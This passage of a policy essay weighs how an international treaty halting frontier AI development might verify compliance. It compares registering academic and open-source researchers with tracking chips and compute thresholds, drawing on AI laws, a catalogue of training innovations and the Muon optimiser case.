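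The objection also applies only to a halt, and most of the measures governments have discussed, such as a channel for AI incidents or mandatory testing of frontier models, are much less restrictive. Publishing a training method would normally not violate agreements like these, and it would help inspectors, who could learn from the paper how much a small cluster can now do. An exemption like the one in export controls would suit such agreements reasonably well.

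If listing leaves people free to publish, supporters of an exemption cannot base their case on the freedom to publish. They have to rely on narrower claims, mainly that inspectors can already see open work.

Human-rights law withstands the objection better than export law does, because it does not depend on who receives the knowledge. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts precautions against harm that threatens human life or is "serious and effectively irreversible", and people who want a halt expect superintelligence to do harm of that kind. But the Committee applies precaution more readily to the uses of science than to research itself, where any limit must be lawful and proportionate. In controversial cases, it wants the public to know the risks and deliberate openly about whether to accept them. A government that joined a halt could therefore restrict open research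 if it showed that no milder measure would work, but it would need a separate justification for listing the researchers.

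## The case for tracking computing power and institutions instead of people

A third group thinks a treaty should place its duties on large training runs and the institutions that host them, rather than on listed academics. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips far more reliably than they can count people who understand machine learning. A professor would come under the rules only by using enough computing power to cross a threshold, regardless of the subject of the work or whether the results were meant for publication.

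### Why chips are easier to count than people

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judge that monitoring the relevant people is "likely infeasible", mainly because a government that opens a known research team to inspectors still cannot show that no other team exists.

Governments can hide chips as well as people, but the supply of chips is finite, so inspectors can calculate the most that could be hidden. If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 980,000, a secret project there can have at most 20,000. Inspectors can't do the same calculation for researchers, because nobody knows the starting total and a government can always train more.

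The sum is only as accurate as the starting total for chips. A secret factory would make that total too low, but one is unlikely at the cutting edge, where a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the necessary lithography machines. Smuggling is a more immediate problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and expects governments to find new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold.

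A government could also confine a forbidden project to trusted staff and threaten potential whistleblowers and their families. Harack and colleagues think interviews can work well when little is at stake, but not when a state would go to great lengths to hide something. Security is another obstacle, because even an important researcher's home or work address could be useful to a hostile intelligence service.

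These problems are worst in secret state projects. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower systems can be useful in open settings, such as academic research in open societies. Inspectors could therefore be well informed about academics and still learn very little about a military laboratory.

Researchers are not necessarily easy to track, although supporters of lists can point out that there are far fewer of them than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict, while Nvidia alone was expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs to AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. Chips do well on both counts, but researchers do less well because they also work on other things and many more people could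 learn the necessary skills.

Algorithms are a harder case for those who favour tracking computing power and institutions, because a university group can develop them without many chips. They are fairly specialised, but they take up almost no space, so inspectors cannot count them as they count chips.

### Witnesses without a general register

A treaty can track both chips and people. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. One uses security features inside AI chips, a second taps the data passing between chips, and a third uses sensors to measure things like power use. The other three are the personnel-based methods described earlier.

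The scheme applies only to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so very few university groups would come close to that threshold.

Inspectors would need some names for the whistleblower programme, but they could get them from the organisations running large projects. Each organisation would regularly send its relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, the employer could not tell who had reported something. To check that the right people had come, inspectors could look at publication records and social media, and test whether visitors knew what someone in their job should know. A university hosting a large project would send only the people working on it.

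Many useful witnesses would not be on a list of AI researchers. Baker and colleagues note that a hidden data centre needs builders, maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers, and finance and procurement staff. Someone who processes invoices for cooling equipment might know more about the site than a machine learning professor would.

They suggest one exception. A government trying to defeat the monitoring equipment would probably need experts in hardware security, and inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students. This list would select academics by subject, but it would be short and have a narrow purpose.

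Personnel-based methods could also be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think it would take a few years of serious work before inspectors could verify rules about data-centre computations. If governments signed a treaty next year, they might have to rely on personnel-based methods at first, even if they intended to switch to tracking chips later.

### A week on 16 chips

Under the MIRI draft's limits, a rule based on computing power would affect academics who use clusters larger than 16 H100s, which must be declared, or do training runs above 10²² FLOP, which need approval.

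An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in an 8-bit number format. Training never keeps a chip fully busy, and Scher and colleagues assume that it achieves half this speed. Sixteen chips would then manage:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

In a 16-bit format the chips run at half the speed, so reaching the monitoring threshold takes about two weeks. The ban on new models starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times that threshold, and the same machines would need two years to reach it even at the faster speed. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips partly because people with undeclared chips could reach the monitoring threshold but would find it impractical to reach the ban threshold.

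Using 16 chips for a week takes about 2,700 chip-hours. That would cost around $5,400 at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that Baker and colleagues assume in one of their cost estimates. Many research groups could afford that, including groups that own no H100s.

The threshold would still not affect most academics. Theorists don't train models, and neither do groups that test existing models without changing their parameters. A student with one H100 would have to run it continuously for about four months to reach 10²² FLOP. Baker and colleagues put a high-end gaming card at roughly a third of an H100's computing power, so a student using one would need almost a year.

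A group that trains its own language models for weeks at a time would certainly be affected. Before each run above the threshold, it would have to give inspectors supervised access to its code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. It could use only approved techniques. A new training method would presumably not be approved yet, so its inventor could test it only in smaller runs.

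Groups that adapt existing models face a stricter limit. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and bans it above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, so a lab could break the ban on hardware it didn't have to declare. The cap on undeclared clusters is therefore much less useful against post-training than against the training of new models.

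The chip rule would also affect people who don't train large models. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, and it gives three eight-chip servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. Three professors in the same building who each bought one of these servers could therefore own a covered cluster between them without ever working together. Every supercomputer would also count, including one that a university used mainly for climate science.

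The state would have to report each cluster's location and the type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It might also have to move small clusters into larger data centres, where their owners could still use them remotely. This could be a serious nuisance for a university, but its computing staff would do most of the work, and the register would not have to change when students graduated.

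### How AI laws treat universities and open projects

Legislators have so far regulated AI models and their developers rather than individual researchers. Their computing-power thresholds are far higher than those in the MIRI draft, and 16 H100s would take much longer to reach them.

| Training computation | Time on 16 H100s | What applies above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | MIRI draft: monitoring and prior approval |
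| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | MIRI draft: ban on post-training |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | MIRI draft: ban on training new models |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | EU AI Act: the model is presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years | California and New York: the model counts as a frontier model |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also generally exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Companies as well as universities can use both exemptions.

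Once a general-purpose model is on the EU market, the Act treats it more leniently if it is open. A developer that releases the parameters under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and to businesses building on their models. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so a large open-weight developer has much the same duties as a closed one.

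New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing power for research in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's equivalent law, SB 53, has no such exemption. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version also leaves out "distilled" models, smaller ones that developers train to imitate a larger model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

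California and New York reserve the heaviest duties for developers with revenues above $500 million a year. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes an earlier New York text that instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. That test would have excluded universities, which would never spend that much on training, but many large ones take in well over $500 million a year. In California, the compute threshold therefore keeps them out. To cross it, a university would need about 33 times the computation that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

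California's approach fits the argument for tracking computing power better than New York's. If the size of a training run is what matters, a university that trained a frontier model should have the same duties as a company. New York would exempt the university as long as the work was academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a shared computing centre that inspectors counting chips would want on record. These exemptions may do little harm in a transparency law, but in a treaty to halt development they would give restricted work a place to continue, which is what supporters of listing researchers worry about.

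Treaty negotiators could copy the form of these laws but would need lower thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below both the European and the American thresholds, though the MIRI draft would have banned it.

### When methods improve

A threshold in FLOP protects less and less as training becomes more efficient. Barnett says it works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that people can train below the threshold is harmless. Better training methods undermine both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year.

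The natural reply is to lower the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the verification authority could do this immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Lowering the threshold works for a while. Suppose that 16 H100s is the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored today. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the safe limit falls to a single H100 in two and a half years, and to one high-end gaming card a year after that. If it improves 60-fold each year, the limit reaches the gaming card in about 11 months. The decline might start later, since Scher and colleagues think models at the 10²² level have so far been innocuous, which leaves some margin. But Barnett expects controls on computing power to become infeasible if a single consumer card becomes enough to train a catastrophically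 dangerous model.

Inspectors would struggle well before then. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 therefore already depends heavily on owners declaring their chips honestly.

Each reduction would also cover more universities. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible future limit. Under that limit, a lab with two ordinary eight-chip servers would have to declare them. After a few more reductions, the treaty would cover almost every academic who trained models, and the effect on them would be much like being listed by subject.

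Governments could slow efficiency gains by restricting research. If restrictions held these gains to 20% a year, the safe limit would take about 21 years to fall from 16 H100s to one gaming card. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. A treaty that controlled only computing power would therefore be a poor way to enforce a long halt.

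A research ban would not itself require a list of academics, but inspectors would need some way to detect banned work on small, undeclared machines. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which would require a personnel list, but warns that this would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

Developers might also evade a chip limit by splitting one training run among many small clusters. For example, a dozen university labs could each stay under the limit and still train a large model together. The MIRI draft treats chips that are networked to work together as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but enforcing the rule would require detecting the violation. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a skilled adversary might get around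 the traffic checks.

Open-weight models create a different gap. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. If a developer released the weights of a dangerous model, people could run it on clusters far too small to monitor. The treaty would have to stop the developer before the release, because a list of everyone who downloaded the weights would come too late.

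How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to oversee the newest and largest systems, so that societies have time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. Such an agreement could keep its threshold at thousands of chips, or raise it as frontier projects grew, and nearly all university groups could remain outside it indefinitely.

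## Can university labs and open-weight projects produce methods that matter at the frontier?

An agreement can safely exempt university groups only if they rarely invent methods that matter at the frontier. Otherwise, a threshold of thousands of chips will miss the people whose ideas make the next model cheaper to train. The leading companies disclose little about how they build closed models, so the evidence comes mostly from developers who release weights with long technical reports.

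### Where the methods in two open-weight models came from

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. It catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The catalogue includes methods that the two models inherited from their predecessors, but leaves out famous papers that neither developer used.

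Barnett estimated how much computation it took to develop each innovation by adding up the computation for every model the original researchers trained for their paper, including side experiments. For the transformer, this came to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its inventors at Google ran everything on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could check the answers without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Developing one method for splitting a model across chips took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

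Barnett then worked out how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on computing power. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Scher, who relies on this result, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let people own twice that many chips without declaring them.

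However, small clusters don't always belong to universities. Barnett's appendix classes 29 of the innovations as industrial and only seven (19%) as academic. The table gives their hardware in H100 equivalents, converted at Barnett's rate.

| Academic innovation | Year | What it does | Computation (FLOP) | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation | 2014 | Divides work among groups of threads on a chip | Negligible | Under 0.01 |
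| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Adjusts parameters during training (an optimiser) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up a transformer's central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Spreads long texts over many chips | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400 |
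| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Finishes training on the best available data | 1.25 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Six of the seven used less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-2, and five needed no more than three H100s. The MIRI draft's chip rules would not have restricted those five.

But twelve of the 29 industrial innovations, including the transformer, also fall below 10²¹ FLOP. A list of academics would therefore have covered only a third of the innovations below that level, and inspectors worried about invention on small clusters would have had more reason to watch company staff.

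The academic methods also show how hard it would have been to choose the right people to list. Warp specialisation and byte-pair encoding are older than the transformer, and byte-pair encoding came out of research on translating rare words. An official compiling a register of frontier AI researchers in 2015 would probably have overlooked the people who did that research, including Rico Sennrich, who later co-wrote the RMSNorm paper. Three of the seven innovations came from Britain or Germany, so a register limited to the United States and China would also have missed the researchers behind those.

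Universities may be losing ground. They account for four of the 15 innovations from before 2022 and three of the 21 since, although these numbers are too small to establish a trend. Barnett finds that the computation behind a typical innovation (excluding those that needed almost none) has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of only 1.3. If hardware needs keep rising at this rate, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Few university groups could get that many, though Barnett also thinks that people short of chips would put more effort into ideas that take little computation to test.

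### What the academic label leaves out

The catalogue gives each innovation a single sector label, which leaves out part of its origin when the work crossed sectors. A doctoral student may spend a year in a company's laboratory, for example, and a paper may have authors from both a university and a company.

The academic work on context parallelism used the equivalent of 400 H100s, while a well-funded university lab owns about 16. The annealing experiments would have occupied all of such a lab's H100s for about three months. In both cases, someone outside the lab very probably supplied the chips, and inspectors could have asked that supplier who was using them.

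The catalogue also leaves out the earlier work that a paper builds on. It lists the transformer as industrial, but the transformer relies on attention, a technique that lets a model give more weight to the relevant words in a text. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and the Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention for machine translation a few years before. If Barnett had counted such earlier work, the academic share would almost certainly be higher.

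Another bias is that developers like to use and cite their own work. DeepSeek's staff developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3. Without those five, the academic share rises only slightly, from 19% to 23%.

A more serious gap is that nobody can do the same count for closed models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have better unpublished methods, in which case universities contribute a smaller share at the true frontier than they did to Llama 3. Barnett also leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Post-training has generally needed much less computing power than pretraining, so universities might do better there.

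Finally, Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers reported. Failed attempts also use computing power, as does the follow-up work needed to show that a method still helps in a much larger model. That follow-up work matters a good deal to the question of whether to list academics.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Many methods save more computation in a large model than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) concluded this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* after trying to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed a small transformer's modern features one at a time and measured how much extra computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most features reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the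 transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Scher and colleagues' figure of about seven for the transformer can therefore be right for one scale at most.

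A second change also helps mainly at scale. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. They attribute 88% of the progress they could explain to the two changes together, measured on a logarithmic scale because savings multiply.

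These large factors are extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has, and a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data themselves, and their study stops in 2023. They can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, which leaves a further factor of 6.5 unexplained.

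Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit appears in large models is compatible with Barnett's finding that half of the innovations needed only a small cluster. Barnett measures how much computation it took to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much computation the method saves once people use it at a given size. The transformer took little computation to invent and became very valuable at scale. The Chinchilla result required training many fairly large models, and Barnett estimates that this took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the transformer. Both innovations are in Barnett's catalogue, and both came from companies.

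Researchers with small clusters therefore struggle mainly to find out which of their ideas are good. Scher cites the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on ideas that do well in small experiments and then disappoint in larger ones. Ideas can also do badly in small experiments and improve with scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. The methods they call compute-independent, when combined, made training up to 3.5 times more efficient at the sizes they tried. Others, which they had expected to need scale, made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. A student testing one of these on a single chip would probably have abandoned it.

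Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small ones. University labs can run far larger experiments than the small ones in that study, so the finding is a weak reason to ignore them. The 2023 level at which the study finds a gain of 3,360 is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in nine or ten days. A university group can therefore get most of the benefit of known methods, but it cannot easily show that a new method still works at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company with a large cluster has to run that test.

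### From a hobby contest to a trillion parameters

The optimiser Muon shows how an open project can produce a method that matters at the frontier. It began in the NanoGPT speedrun, which *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) describes as a competition to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time. Anyone can enter, and the code is public. A contributor who blogs as varunneal says competitors have cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes, partly by refining Muon.

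AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts each parameter more or less separately. Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together, reshaping each update so that no single direction dominates. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that, in early tests on a very small scale, the optimiser improved the speed record for GPT-2 training by a factor of 1.35 and made it possible to match the performance of the largest GPT-2 model with $175 of computing.

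Many new optimisers look good at this size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, Stanford University, 2025) compared ten of them with AdamW and found that many claims of a twofold speedup came from badly tuned comparisons. Adjusting one setting in a popular AdamW recipe doubled its speed. Muon and similar optimisers were up to 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion.

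The Stanford group used hardware equivalent to about 12 H100s. Its largest models had 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on up to 192 billion tokens (word fragments), so the largest run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The hardware and the compute were both under the MIRI draft's limits, so inspectors would not have monitored the work. Someone who extended the downward trend might also have concluded that Muon would be useless in a frontier model.

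Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried it anyway. According to *MuonAll* (2025), a Moonshot team first added weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates for different parameters. The team then trained a model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took about 10²³ FLOP.

Further problems appeared in larger models. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on its next big model, describes a test of a 53-billion-parameter model in which the scores that determine how much weight the model gives one token when processing another quickly passed 1,000. Scores that large tend to make training unstable. The team invented QK-Clip, which checks the highest score after each update and shrinks the parameters responsible if it exceeds a limit. With a limit of 100, Moonshot trained the 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on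 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error. This run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times as much as the largest run in the Stanford study.

Moonshot was also lucky. *Dion3* (2026) points out that Moonshot's training software happened to store data in a layout that suited Muon, and that its model design and the way it spread the model over many chips kept the extra work small. A developer with a different setup would have had more trouble.

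Muon has held up fairly well since then. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that it matched or beat AdamW on two newer model designs, in runs of about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and that its advantage grew when the model processed more text between updates. The makers of the Chinese model GLM 4.5 adopted Muon, according to varunneal. PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models, now includes Muon and lets users set the size of its updates using either Jordan's method or Moonshot's.

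A public contest produced a frontier-relevant method, and a company was using it in a trillion-parameter model the following year. This is the best evidence for listing open-source contributors. But it is a single case that people remember because it succeeded, and it doesn't show how many speedrun tricks fail in larger models.

A list also seems unlikely to have added much, since Jordan's name was on the code from the start. If a treaty had been in force, the useful warning would have come from Moonshot, where engineers spent months and used a great many chips to make the method work at scale. Inspectors tracking those chips could have reviewed the training code and found Muon in it. A secret project would have to do similar work on hidden chips, and Jordan would be no more likely than anyone else to know about it.

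### Whole models from universities and open projects

Universities and non-profit groups also train complete models. A common rule of thumb gives the computation for a training run:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training software works out how to correct it. In September 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

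6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. For these models, the formula counts only the parameters in use. The table shows the formula's results for several other open projects, with Kimi K2 for comparison. Ai2 is a non-profit institute in Seattle. Marin is an open project with close ties to Stanford, and its code repository also holds the work of Wen and colleagues. MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and its K2 Team described its latest models in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

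| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect and outside contributors | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 32B | Marin | 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | 2026 | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
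| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI | 2026 | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Access to a supercomputer is not enough to put a university at the frontier. The Swiss universities that made Apertus used about twice as much computation as Moonshot, but Apertus was never a frontier model. Its makers cared more about covering many languages and respecting the wishes of website owners than about topping benchmarks.

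MBZUAI has come closer. It trained six models, using about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all. The K2 Team compared the largest model with four other open-weight models from around the same time and found that it came first or second on most tests of coding and agent tasks. It also beat GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, on one test of using software tools, though it did worse on expert-level science.

The university also contributed new methods. One of its models uses a new mixture-of-experts technique inside the attention calculation and nearly matches a conventional MBZUAI model that was trained on the same data and uses seven times as many parameters per token. Much of that saving may come from the model's ordinary mixture-of-experts layers, so it is unclear how much the new technique contributes. The team trained all six models with AdamW, the academic optimiser from 2017, rather than Muon.

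The K2 Team published nearly everything, including the training data, the code and 380 intermediate versions of the models. Under a treaty that halted development, such a release would be a bigger concern than a paper describing a single technique, because it gives a newcomer a complete training recipe.

MBZUAI is an unusual university, however. Its institute for building large models has access to a large cluster of Nvidia H200s. An inspector counting chips would find it without a list of professors. The same is true of almost every project in the table, since all but one used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban new models.

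The exception is INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet using outside contributors' computers on three continents. A chip limit could miss a run like this, but INTELLECT-1 took only a fiftieth of the computation that Kimi K2 did. A personnel list would be a poor way to find the contributors, because they did not need to know anything about AI research.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

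As of December 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, though the gap depends heavily on the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play the board game Risk against the clock. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, announced in April 2026, played about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or slightly worse, even though the Google model was 10 to 13 months older. This result comes from a single, unusual game.

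The gap was also wide in computer security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reviews tests of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot announced in July. On a benchmark for exploiting flaws in a piece of browser software, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, but remained well behind the closed models. It completed a long attack scenario in 10% of its attempts, compared with 60–70% for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen the full difference.

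Most of the open-source developers with this narrow lag are companies, such as Moonshot or Nvidia (which makes Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the models in the K2 Team's comparison), so a treaty rule for company staff would already cover them. The lag, which people sometimes cite as a reason for a treaty to cover open-source developers, therefore doesn't show that most of them need a separate rule.

Volunteer projects are nowhere near training a model of that quality. They contribute methods, which any lab can use as soon as they are published. Muon, for example, was available to both OpenAI and Moonshot on the day Jordan published the code.

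### Whom an open project could list, and who would file

A treaty that covered open projects would need to specify which members to list. This is fairly simple for an institution such as MBZUAI. *K2-Horizon* credits more than 90 people, most as core contributors, and groups them by the work they did. The university could send inspectors a similar list each year. It would still have to decide whether to include project managers and people who only ran evaluations. It would also need its own records to distinguish staff from outside collaborators, since the credits do not list employers.

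The speedrun is much harder. It has a maintainer, Jordan, who looks after the main code repository, and a group of core authors. The project's standard citation, which *modded-nanogpt-remixed* (Srivastava, 2025) reproduces, lists nine core authors, two of them only by username. Other contributors may have added a single record. A longer list of contributors in *modded-nanogpt* (Jordan) has 23 entries. Nearly all are usernames, and only one has a link to a company.

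Even real names would be hard to match. One contributor appears as Vlado Boza in the citation for Muon and as Boza Vlado in the citation for the speedrun, with a username in the longer list. Srivastava made a separate version of the speedrun code, and a slightly fuller form of the name appears among the core contributors to K2-Horizon. This seems very likely to be the same person, but a register might have one entry from the university and another from a volunteer project, with nothing to connect them.

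With no employer to file the declaration, the maintainer might have to do it, since they know which contributions mattered and could probably name most of the core authors. But requiring a volunteer to collect strangers' identities for a foreign inspectorate would drive many maintainers away, and contributors who objected could copy the code and continue working elsewhere.

The contributors themselves could have a duty to register once their work became significant, but nobody knows at the time whether it is significant. The people who improved the speedrun in 2024 were trying to train a tiny model quickly, and they could not have known that a Chinese company would soon use their optimiser in a model with a trillion parameters. Some future contributors may be AI agents rather than people. Prime Intellect set agents to work on the speedrun and found that they were very good at tuning and combining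 methods, though they still needed to build on records set by humans.

A more practical rule would require whoever uses a public method at large scale to declare it. Moonshot could have declared that it was testing Muon, said where the method came from and named its engineers who were adapting it. Inspectors would then hear about the few open-source ideas that turned out to matter, and the volunteers would not have to file anything. A government running a secret project would not make such a declaration, but giving inspectors the names of all 23 speedrunners would not make it more likely to.

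If negotiators still insisted on listing people in open projects, they could list only maintainers and core authors, and not people who had contributed only once or twice. For the speedrun, this would mean nine people. The project's own citation gives seven of their names, but the other two chose to work under pseudonyms, so inspectors would have to unmask them.

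## Does the line between publishable and controlled research hold in practice?

If a treaty exempted open research, someone would have to decide during a project whether it counted as open. American universities have made that decision for decades under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian technology with possible military uses. The EAR's fundamental research exclusion applies the idea behind NSDD-189 to licensing, and it is probably the best available guide to how a treaty exemption would work day to day.

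### How the exclusion works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the regulations, sets out the exclusion in section 734.8, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. A university first checks that the work is science, engineering or mathematics of a kind whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It then checks whether the researchers have accepted any restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. If they haven't, and they intend to publish, the regulations do not apply to the results, so nobody has to request a licence. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion applies whether or not a journal accepts the paper.

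A single clause in a sponsor's contract can make a project lose the exclusion, even if the sponsor never uses it. A company that pays for research may read the paper before publication to protect patent rights, as long as this causes only a temporary delay, or to remove confidential information that it gave the researchers. If the company can block publication for other reasons, the results no longer count as intended for publication until the restriction ends. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by their own choice, for example by deciding to keep a result secret and start a company.

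Research that loses the exclusion is still legal. However, Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that the researchers may need a licence to share the technology with foreigners, depending on what it is, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The exclusion applies only to what a project produces. If a company lends a laboratory a controlled chip design, the design stays controlled, even if the laboratory publishes everything it learns. Otherwise, a company could avoid the regulations by lending controlled information to a professor. The University of Hawaii warns its researchers that foreign nationals may be free to see a project's results but not the data a sponsor supplied for it.

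This matters on a campus because an export can happen without anything leaving the building. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can be a conversation, a viewing of plans or hands-on training, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, a Chinese student on a visa, so a professor who explains a controlled design to that student has, in law, exported it to China. The professor needs no licence to explain the results of fundamental research to the same student.

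### The rule applied to an AI project

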